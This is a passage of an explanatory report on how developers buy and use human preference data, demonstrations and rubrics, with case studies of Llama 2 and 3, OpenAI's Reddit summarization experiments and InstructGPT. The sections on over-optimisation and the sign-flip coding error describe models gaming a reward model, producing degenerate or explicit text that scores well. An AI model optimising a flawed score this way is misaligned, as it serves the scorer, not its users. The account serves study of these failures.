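Many developers buy comparisons from specialist companies such as Scale AI, a process Lambert describes. Vendors have a limited number of workers and prefer large accounts and well-known names, so a new customer may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win a team's business. Buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, which are long documents covering corner cases and priorities. If the work needs mathematicians or programmers, the buyer has to reserve them weeks ahead and can't simply postpone when its model is late.

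In Lambert's example, a fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries of data. The early weeks are mostly for calibration, as the developer's team finds out what the raters have misunderstood and corrects the instructions. The team expects to throw away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. If it doesn't, the deliveries continue, and the raters spend the last weeks comparing responses from a model that the developers don't trust.

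Discarding batches raises the price of each comparison a team keeps. At $5 each, $500,000 buys 100,000 comparisons. If the team discards the first two of six equal batches, it keeps about 67,000 comparisons, which works out to $7.50 each. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of the business.

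Some data vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid buyers to publish what they make with the data, which may be one reason outsiders know so little about this part of training. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods.

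### Why comparisons go stale

The timing matters so much because each comparison is about two particular responses, and the model soon stops writing responses like them. Suppose that in the first week the model often advises people to ignore a rude neighbour, and raters prefer its other suggestion, a calm conversation. By the fifth week, training has almost eliminated the advice to ignore the neighbour. Both responses now suggest a conversation, but one also cites a noise law that doesn't exist. The first week's comparisons don't cover that difference. A reward model trained on them alone can't reliably score it, and reinforcement learning may then make the language model produce more of whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly.

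Meta's researchers warned that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the language model's responses change. They therefore gathered fresh comparisons on the latest version of Llama 2 before each new round of training.

Written demonstrations stay useful for longer than preference data because a good answer remains good whichever model trains on it. Lambert adds that supervised fine-tuning usually starts from the base model and that its loss doesn't need a second, worse answer for contrast, so the data isn't tied to the current model's habits. Developers therefore have less need to rush when buying written answers.

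Developers can replace stale comparisons more cheaply with AI feedback, because they can have a new set labelled for hundreds of dollars instead of signing another contract. Lee and colleagues also tried having a language model score each response during training, which removes the separate reward model and the need to keep it up to date.

### How Meta changed its mind

Demonstrations can also become outdated when the model learns to write as well as the people who supplied them, as happened with Meta's Llama 2. Meta's researchers began SFT with public collections of instructions and answers, but decided that many of these were too uniform and too low in quality for training a dialogue model. They set aside millions of examples and paid vendors for several thousand better ones, and the results improved notably. They also found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different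 models.

After collecting 27,540 demonstrations, Meta's researchers compared the human-written answers in 180 examples with answers from the model they had just trained. To their surprise, the model's answers were often about as good, so they stopped buying demonstrations and moved the effort to comparisons. They eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. Meta didn't publish what it paid, but at $1 each the comparisons would have cost about $1.4 million.

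Raters wrote a prompt, read replies from two variants of the model, chose the better reply, and marked how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". The comparisons arrived weekly, and Meta used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. Until the fourth version, it used only rejection sampling, in which a reward model picked the best responses. It then added a reinforcement-learning algorithm. So for most of the project, Meta used the 1.4 million comparisons to choose better demonstrations.

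This is good evidence of what Meta chose and why, but much weaker evidence that the choice made the model better. The sample of 180 was small, and Meta published no score for the check. Meta also didn't train a second Llama 2 with the comparison budget spent on more demonstrations, so nobody knows how that model would have turned out. The check showed that the model had caught up with one group of writers. That is a sound reason to stop paying them, but another developer might have hired better writers instead.

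A year later, Meta mixed the kinds of data much more freely for Llama 3. To teach the model to use tools such as a search engine, Meta had annotators compare two candidate messages and choose the better one. If both had serious problems, the annotators edited one, which turned the comparison into a demonstration. Meta had first trained the model on examples written by earlier versions of Llama 3 so that the annotators would have less to correct. Meta also made the annotators' tasks harder as the model improved.

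Meta also stopped asking people for work they did badly or slowly. Few people want to read a very long document to write one question about it, so an earlier version of Llama 3 wrote most of the examples for long texts. For mathematics, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and Meta kept those that reached the right answer. People still supplied problems in areas where the model was weak.

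Meta still relied more on human preferences for qualities that a program can't check, including tone. Annotators wrote instructions for how the model should behave, such as acting as a cheerful meal planner for a busy family, and then talked with it to judge whether it followed them. Meta used these judgements in reward modelling, response filtering, SFT and DPO.

### What the open recipes disclose

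Like Meta, other developers generally shifted towards model-written data. Lambert summarises the published training recipes of several models, and the table compares three of them with Llama 2.

| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 10,000, mainly by people | Responses to 33,000 prompts | None |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 27,540 bought from vendors | 1.4 million | None |
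| Tülu 3, 2024 | About 1 million, mainly by other models | About 1 million pairs | About 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Over 100,000, then about 800,000, filtered from model outputs | Used in the last stage | Long runs, until scores stop rising |

The number of demonstrations grew about a hundredfold between InstructGPT and Tülu 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The Tülu 3 data contain about 500 million tokens, or roughly 375 million words. At 500 finished words an hour, people would need 750,000 hours to write that much, which would cost $15 million at $20 an hour. Ai2 instead got most of its answers from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

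Developers use synthetic demonstrations for their quality as well as their low price. According to Lambert, models of GPT-4's level write better answers than most people a developer could hire in large numbers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. In this respect, SFT has become a way to pass on an existing model's abilities. But that model may itself have gone through preference fine-tuning, in which case its answers reflect human judgements that somebody else paid for. This is part of why synthetic demonstrations are cheap.

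Developers' records on comparisons are more mixed. Tülu 3 and Ai2's later Olmo 3 both use DPO, and NVIDIA has trained several of its Nemotron models on a mixture of human preferences from Scale AI and feedback from language models. Lambert says the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and outsiders don't know how much they use in their latest models. The open recipes therefore give the most detail about the data that developers are most willing to share. Lambert also says nobody has studied whether human judgements give finer control over how a product behaves.

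Developers of the largest open models of 2026 often train several specialist versions of a model, for example one for mathematics and one for programming, and then use them to train the final model. This last stage differs from both ordinary SFT and preference fine-tuning. The final model generates its own responses, and the training algorithm compares the probabilities that the final model and a specialist assign to each token. Tokens to which the specialist assigns a higher probability become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Lambert reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with nine specialists, while Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 were each trained with more than ten.

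In this method, called on-policy distillation, the model learns to imitate a teacher, as in SFT, but trains on text it generates itself, as in reinforcement learning. This stage needs no new human judgement, so any human preferences must come from the earlier training of the specialists or of the model they all started from.

### Where the human money goes now

Developers still pay for human work. Lambert says that, apart from comparisons, people are now mainly used to write prompts, which determine the topics a model is trained on, and to produce tasks at the limit of what models can do. A growing part of this work is writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers to a single prompt.

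A rubric for the question about the neighbour might require a reply to suggest something the user can do this week, avoid insulting the neighbour, and say where any law it cites applies. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It has ten criteria, some marked as hard rules (there must be exactly five artefacts) and others as looser principles. Other rubrics weight each criterion, with negative weights for common mistakes. A language model grades several responses against the rubric, and reinforcement learning makes those that score higher more likely.

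Rubrics avoid some weaknesses of the older kinds of data. They describe a good answer without referring to a particular pair of responses, so they become outdated more slowly than comparisons. Many different good answers can satisfy a rubric, whereas a demonstration contains only one. The standard is also no longer purely relative, because even the best response the model has produced can fail. Their weakness is that the grader may misread a criterion or reward a response that meets it only superficially.

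Language models write many rubrics, but experts write some of the most demanding ones. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI to do their old jobs, follows a content marketer it calls Katya. After losing her work to ChatGPT, she joined a project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people on the project were writing questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The project stopped two days after she started. Her next job was to rate real conversations, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was right.

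According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid billions of dollars in total for such criteria from professionals. The first advertisement Katya saw offered at least $45 an hour for copywriting. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task costs $135 in wages alone.

Specialists can earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. At $400 an hour, a lawyer's 15-minute comparison of two answers costs $100, about 150 times the price that Lee and colleagues calculated for a pair of Reddit summaries. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) describes experts who earn $100 an hour or more to evaluate a model's responses or demonstrate how they would approach a problem.

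AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026 in *The AI Training Rate Card*. For work in law, medicine and finance open to people in the United States, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst $24. These are advertised rates, and recruiters have good reason to publicise the highest. The rates also exclude the platform's own costs and profit, which a developer has to cover.

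Estimates of the whole market are rougher still. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang found that the total estimated 2024 revenue of large data-labelling companies was 3.1 times the computing costs of six well-known models. But the revenue covers everything those companies sold to every customer, while the computing costs cover only each model's final training run. Leaving out experiments and failed runs understates the cost of computing.

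The two case studies assume that each expert example costs $100. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model with about 140,000 training samples, that puts the cost of data at $14 million, compared with $500,000 for computing. The data figure is an estimate of the cost if people had labelled every sample, not a record of what the developer spent. If models or programs did most of the work, the actual cost would be much lower.

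Investors expect the demand for human work to last. They valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025, and the company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Both numbers come from people with a stake in the business. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports, citing two people who know of the plans, that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia and is looking for customers among Chinese AI developers.

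## The controlled experiment on Reddit summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained some models only on Reddit posts and the TL;DR summaries their posters wrote, and trained others further on paid raters' comparisons of summaries. They then asked people which models' summaries were better. An experiment like this can show how a model would have turned out with different training data, which developers' records can't show because a developer usually trains a model only one way. Summarization suits this kind of test because summaries are short and a rater can check each one against the post.

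### Summaries that nobody had to buy

Michael Völske, Martin Potthast, Shahbaz Syed and Benno Stein published the TL;DR dataset in 2017. According to Webis (2019), the German research group that distributes the dataset, most summaries then available for training reused sentences from the original text. Reddit users summarise their stories in new words and label the summaries "TL;DR", so a program can use the text before the label as the input and the text after it as the output.

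Like r/relationships, the forum r/tifu requires a TL;DR in every post. People post there about embarrassing mishaps, and the summary has to describe what happened and its consequences. *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks* (2018), which introduces a dataset from that forum, notes that posts breaking the rules don't stay up. Posters therefore do the work of a hired summariser without pay, and they know better than anyone what their post is about. But they write for readers who can scroll up to the full post, and they may be joking or in a hurry. Webis describes the summaries as noisy and full of slang, and the dataset's page on Hugging Face warns that abusive language may remain despite filtering.

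Counts of the dataset vary. Webis (2017) gives about 4 million pairs from 2006 to 2016, the release on Hugging Face has 3,848,330, and Stiennon and colleagues started from about 3 million posts. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, all comments, updates to earlier posts, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts on topics such as graphic sex or suicide. They kept only posts from forums that the general public could understand, which left 287,790. They then removed summaries with too much profanity and any summary shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48, which left 123,169 pairs, about one in 24 of the original posts. Roughly two thirds of these are about relationships.

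This filtering needed no raters, but it improved the free data. A reward model trained later gave the discarded summaries lower scores, implying that they were about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred. So the supervised models in the experiment learned from Reddit users' better summaries.

They also started with some ability to do the task. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the text of 8 million web pages. When OpenAI's researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, GPT-2 continued with a rudimentary summary. On an automatic measure of word overlap, these summaries scored barely better than three random sentences from the article. But the score fell by 6.4 points without "TL;DR:", so GPT-2 had evidently learned from the web that summaries usually follow it. OpenAI's explanation is that ordinary web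 text already contains demonstrations of many tasks.

### A first attempt that rewarded copying

OpenAI had already tried to improve such summaries with human judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They collected 60,000 judgements from raters hired through Scale AI, who read a post and picked the best of four summaries each time. The researchers sent the raters new summaries continuously while the model was training.

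The raters preferred the model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own for 96% of posts. This worried the researchers, because the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, skipping greetings and other preamble. The raters slightly preferred an even cruder method, which took the first three sentences of each post. They chose those sentences over the model's summary 55% of the time and over the Reddit author's summary 97% of the time.

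The instructions probably contributed to this. Raters were supposed to penalize summaries for including information that wasn't in the post, but the instructions didn't mention copying. A rater in a hurry can check whether a sentence appears in the post much more quickly than they can judge whether a paraphrase is fair.

But copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked summaries of 30 posts themselves and judged 26 of the copying model's accurate, compared with 8 from the model trained only with SFT on the Reddit pairs and 11 from the model trained with SFT and then preference fine-tuning. The SFT-only model paraphrased fluently but often swapped names or merged two sentences into a false one. Thirty posts is a small sample, but the difference between 26 and 8 is too large to attribute to chance. At this size, the model learned the style of a summary from the Reddit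 pairs much better than it learned accuracy.

The raters' and researchers' choices also differed. With four options, two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Two researchers agreed on 61% of Reddit posts and two raters on 46%, but a researcher and a rater agreed on only 38%. This suggests that the raters shared a standard the researchers didn't hold, and weren't just careless.

The same project had much less trouble training a model to write cheerfully. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to choose the happiest continuation of a passage from a novel. Raters preferred the continuations from a model tuned on 5,000 of these judgements to the original model's 88% of the time, and using 20,000 judgements brought no clear improvement. Cheerfulness is easier to recognise than a good summary, which has to be accurate, complete and readable.

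A coding error in this part of the work showed that training optimises the score it is given, even when that score is wrong. The error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the continuations that raters would like least while still keeping the text fluent. Because the instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

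### How the second experiment worked

For the 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues kept the basic method but changed how they worked with raters. They sent out comparisons in large batches between training runs, which gave them time to check the work. They hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour, and trained them on comparisons that the researchers had already judged. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher by video call. The researchers dismissed the raters who performed worst.

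Raters first read each summary without seeing the post and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

The models resembled GPT-3 and had between 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers began all fine-tuning with SFT on the filtered Reddit pairs. They then trained the 1.3-billion and 6.7-billion models with RLHF, retraining the reward model as more comparisons came in. They trained the first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on all 64,832.

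The feedback models therefore had both the free pairs and the paid comparisons, while the supervised models had only the free pairs. The experiment measures what comparisons add to SFT, not whether they can replace it. About 28,000 of the comparisons also used the free summaries, with the Reddit author's own TL;DR as one of the two candidates.

The raters worked for thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

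### One post and three summaries

One of the posts is by a 20-year-old man who is about to go on his first date. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He met the girl at a festival a few days ago, where they talked, danced and held hands. Tomorrow they will cycle for half an hour to the beach, where it will be too cool to swim. He is nervous and excited, and wants to know what to bring and what to do.

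| Who wrote the summary | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The man himself | A first date "after 3 years in a relationship", at the beach; he is "terrified"; what should he bring and do? | That this is his first date ever, and that it is tomorrow |
| The 6.7-billion supervised model | A date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago; what should he bring, and what should they do? | That it is a first date, that it is tomorrow, and that he is nervous |
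| The 6.7-billion feedback model | His "first ever date", tomorrow, cycling to the beach; he wants tips on what to do and bring, and is nervous and excited; it ends with thanks | The festival and the earlier girlfriend |

The man's own summary is lively but misleading. Anyone who read it without the post would think he had just come out of a long relationship and was dating again. A rater who reads the summary before seeing the post can catch this kind of problem. The supervised model's summary is accurate but leaves out the fact that explains why he is asking. The feedback model's summary contains the most information but is also the longest, at 28 words (including "Thanks!"), compared with 25 for the supervised model's and 21 for the man's.

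### What the raters preferred

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often raters preferred each model's summary to the Reddit author's. The feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model with 13 billion. The feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70% of the time.

Part of this lead comes from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Raters tend to prefer the longer of two short summaries because it has room for more of the story. The researchers estimated this effect with a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from which model wrote each summary and how the lengths compared. If the lengths had been equal, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model would still have won about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

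Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points, and overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model received a 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the Reddit authors. It scored higher than the supervised model on all four measures, and it improved most in coverage.

The supervised model and the Reddit users it was trained to imitate are only three percentage points apart. This is roughly what one would expect, because the SFT loss trains the model to reproduce their summaries, not to improve on them. The 13-billion-parameter model's 43% fits the same explanation, since a larger model can imitate these users more precisely but is still imitating them.

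The feedback model's summary doesn't always score highest. In one post, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so the boss didn't give her any shifts that week. The supervised model's summary scored 3 out of 7 because it incorrectly said she was scheduled for the wrong week. The feedback model's summary was accurate and scored 5. The woman's own TL;DR scored 6, partly because it explained that she wanted to apologise and that her boss was intimidating.

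### Whether the raters' preferences meant anything

The 2019 project showed that a high win rate can be weak evidence of a model's quality. Ziegler and colleagues called it perilous to train a model on a group's judgements and then have that group evaluate it, because the model may just have learned the group's quirks. The value of the 2020 results therefore depends on whether the new raters judged summaries as the researchers would have.

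On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 percentage points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4). Guessing would produce 50%. The 2019 gap between the two groups had gone, though the margins of error are too wide to show that raters understood the researchers better than the researchers understood each other. Across all the comparisons used for training, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time on average, and for the hardest pairs about 65%.

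Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the task itself. In one post, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is having trouble with her bridesmaids. One summary covered both problems but wrongly stated that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only that she might burst into tears and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. A reward model has to learn from thousands of such choices how people weigh a small error against a large omission.

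Noisy judgements were still useful. When Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons that raters had marked with low confidence, the reward model became less accurate, and leaving out the least reliable raters didn't help either. Taking the majority view of three raters on each pair raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers mostly preferred to collect single judgements on three times as many pairs.

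Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so the last 32,000 or so paid judgements added only about one point. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by 1.8 points.

### Judgements, not reinforcement learning, made the difference

The feedback models had information about quality that the supervised models lacked, and they were also trained with a different algorithm. Another test helps to separate the effects of these two differences. The researchers took the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model without training it further and used best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model chose among many summaries of each post. When the chosen summaries had the same average reward-model score as summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning, raters judged the two sets about equally good.

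The researchers then repeated the selection with ROUGE instead of the reward model. ROUGE is a standard automatic measure that needs no human ratings and counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with the one the post's author wrote. If these existing summaries contained enough information about quality, choosing the candidate most like them should have worked. Selecting for ROUGE helped at first, but the improvement stopped sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

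ROUGE also became less useful as the models got better. It agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from the feedback model, which is chance. The probability that a supervised model assigned to a summary was no better a guide, and using a larger supervised model didn't reliably help. On the same summaries, the reward model agreed with raters 62% of the time. ROUGE measures resemblance to the summaries that Reddit posters wrote, so it can't identify a model's best summaries once the model writes better ones than the posters did.

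### When a higher score means a worse summary

The reward model is only an estimate of what raters like, and it was trained on a fairly narrow range of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a language model for high scores before the estimate failed. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained several models with progressively weaker KL penalties and had raters compare the results with the Reddit authors' summaries.

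Light training improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With more training, the predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference levelled off and then fell, an effect called over-optimisation.

One Reddit user had complained that the fridge had been broken for a month and the landlord wouldn't fix it. The most heavily trained model's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a demand for change and "pls halp". Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a colleague who watches Netflix all day and a roommate who secretly charged a friend rent used nearly the same words. Each contained the rough gist of the post, surrounded by phrases that happened to score well. That model's KL divergence from the SFT model was about 250, compared with 18 and 14 for the two feedback models in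 the main results. The KL penalty is therefore essential to the method, and the researchers needed human raters to find out how strong it should be.

The reward model had weaknesses even on ordinary summaries. The researchers had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made a summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 89% of the time, about as often as people preferred it. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Reinforcement learning on such a score will tend to produce longer text than raters want, though the 48-token limit probably limited this effect.

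The researchers took summaries of posts from r/tifu, where people tell stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the irrelevant question about two times in three. Most of its training posts came from people with relationship problems, so it had presumably learned to favor summaries that end by asking for help. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only about a quarter of the time. It also preferred the correct summary over one that swapped the people's roles 97% of the time.

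### News articles and their faulty summaries

The researchers gave the models news articles, without any further training, to see whether they had learned about summaries in general or only about Reddit. The articles came from CNN/Daily Mail, a widely used dataset that pairs stories from the two news sites with their bullet-point highlights. Like TL;DRs, these highlights are already written, so nobody has to be paid to write them. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

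| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion model, SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7-billion base model, with examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7-billion model, SFT and comparisons on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion model, SFT on news highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11-billion Google model, SFT on news highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
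| The article's first three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model summarised news almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news, even though its summaries were little more than half as long. It had learned something from the comparisons that applied outside Reddit. The reward model also agreed with people about news summaries 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%).

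SFT on Reddit pairs transferred much less well. The supervised model scored slightly below the base model, which had only seen some good examples in its prompt. At 1.3 billion parameters the order was reversed, by a similar margin. Some of the poor transfer was due to brevity, since the Reddit pairs had taught the model to write very short summaries and raters wanted more detail about news. But a model trained on an existing dataset also learns the dataset's conventions along with the skill, and these may not suit the next task.

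More surprisingly, the bottom of the table shows that raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the highlights that researchers had used for years as the standard of a good summary. Length explains most of the difference, but Stiennon and colleagues estimated that at the same length as the highlights, the opening sentences would still have scored 5.68, slightly above the highlights' 5.54.

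The researchers suspected a mistake and looked through the ratings. Raters had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more for 20 of the 143 articles. In 13 of those 20, the highlights omitted a key point, apparently because the journalist assumed that readers had already seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters were right and the dataset was at fault.

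One story was about a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The highlights included only that the robots were made of old car parts, had security cameras for heads and came from an artist's earlier show. They left out the company and the event, and scored 3. The summary from the model trained on such highlights also covered the artist, the car parts and the price of hiring the robots but not the event, and scored 4. The summary from the Reddit feedback model scored 5. It named the company and included that it had hired the robots to entertain people at its event.

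A single example can't prove that the model learned this fault from its data, but learning it would certainly lower the SFT loss. The invented details are a worse problem. If a highlight contains a fact that isn't in the article, the SFT loss falls when the model makes that fact more likely, which it can do only by guessing. A developer who uses a free dataset without checking it may therefore end up with a model that makes false statements.

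### The comparison that OpenAI didn't make

The experiment compared models trained on paid judgements with models trained on free summaries, so the feedback models had an advantage in spending as well as in method. A fairer test would have spent the same amount on careful, purpose-written summaries and used those for SFT. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this but considered such a set "prohibitively expensive" and left the test to others.

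If we guess that the raters worked for 3,000 hours and that a trained writer needs ten minutes to read a post and summarise it well, the same time would have produced 18,000 demonstrations. That is far fewer than the 123,169 in the Reddit dataset, but Meta later found about 27,500 good demonstrations sufficient for the SFT stage of a general chat model. A model trained on 18,000 excellent summaries would surely have imitated better writers than the average Reddit user. Nobody knows whether it would have matched the feedback model, so the 61% and 43% results don't show whether comparisons are a better use of raters' time than demonstrations.

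OpenAI's next summary project came closer to an answer because people both wrote demonstrations for SFT and later compared model outputs. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 summarise a novel in small parts, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Collecting a comparison was up to about three times as fast as collecting a demonstration, and on shorter passages reinforcement learning gained more from larger models than SFT did. The final model also clearly outperformed the one trained only on demonstrations, although it matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of books.

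This supports buying comparisons, at least once a model has been trained on some good demonstrations. But the feedback model in Wu and colleagues' main result was again trained on both demonstrations and comparisons, and the advantage of judging answers over writing them may be larger for a difficult task, such as summarising a novel, than for an ordinary request. Later researchers directly compared the two kinds of data at equal budgets, and others replaced the raters in the Reddit experiment with language models.

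### What the free pairs can teach

SFT on the Reddit pairs taught models the form of the task. They wrote a sentence or two in the poster's voice, at about the right length, and usually ended with the question the poster wanted answered. They also copied less from the post. About 49% of the two-word sequences in the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model's summaries followed the post's wording, compared with 61% for the base model. Free pairs may be enough for a developer who wants short, informal summaries about as good as those Reddit users write.

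A model can't learn from the Reddit post-summary pairs to write better summaries than the users did, except through filtering, which requires some way to recognise the better ones. It also can't learn to hold a conversation from them, because no pair shows an assistant asking what a user meant, admitting that it doesn't know, or declining a request. The filters widened this gap by removing posts about suicide, where a careful response matters most.

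Training on paid comparisons can also produce disrespectful summaries. Stiennon and colleagues warn that Reddit posts often contain offensive or biased material and that their models may reproduce it. They asked raters to favour summaries that served the same purpose as the post and, with less weight, matched its style. If a man insults his girlfriend throughout a post, a faithful summary will insult her too, and a rater who follows those instructions should prefer it.

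## InstructGPT against models tuned on existing task collections

The Reddit experiment covered a single task, but people ask an assistant for stories, ideas, explanations and much else. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They also tested a cheap alternative by fine-tuning GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two large collections that other researchers had recently assembled from dozens of existing datasets. Raters then compared the results with InstructGPT.

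### Turning test questions into instructions

Researchers have built hundreds of datasets for testing single language skills, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote the items in 62 of these datasets as instructions. One of the datasets, RTE, tests whether a model can tell if a claim follows from a passage. In one item, the passage states that a magnetic-levitation railway seems technically ready for commercial use, and the model must answer yes or no to whether it follows that the railway is already in commercial use.

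Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset to word the same task in different ways. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging whether one was positive. They fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture and named the resulting model FLAN. To test whether it could follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters and, for each cluster, tested a version of the model that hadn't trained on it. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions worked much worse.

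Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built T0 on the same idea in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They invited other researchers to write the templates, and 36 people contributed. T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task it hadn't been trained on.

Existing datasets can therefore teach a model to follow instructions it wasn't trained on. But the test tasks in both projects were similar to the training tasks, with short answers that a program could score.

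### What OpenAI collected

OpenAI took most of its prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could try its models. A notice there told them that the company might train on their data. The researchers kept at most 200 prompts per customer and tested the models only on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. At first, however, few customers typed plain instructions, so about 40 contractors wrote the first prompts. They also wrote the demonstrations, ranked the models' outputs and did most of the final judging.

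| Training stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT figure overstates the variety of the demonstrations, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several example questions and answers, and the researchers turned each set into several training items. The reward-model figure understates the number of comparisons. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 prompts gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties.

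Fine-tuning took much less computing than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured both in petaflop/s-days, each equal to running a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. SFT on the largest model took 4.9, or 0.13% of that, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. These figures don't include the contractors' pay.

### What the raters preferred

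The main evaluation compared 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. To give the untuned model a fair chance, two researchers each spent an hour looking for text that, placed before the user's request, would make the model follow instructions. They used the text that the reward model scored highest. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first model |
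|---|---|
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with the prepared prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT against the SFT model | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN against the SFT model | 29.8% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 against the SFT model | 26.8% ± 2 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

Tuning GPT-3 on FLAN or T0 improved it only to about the level that the prepared prompt reached without training. Ouyang and colleagues describe both tuned models as slightly worse than the SFT model, but they lost seven in ten comparisons with it, which seems like more than a slight difference.

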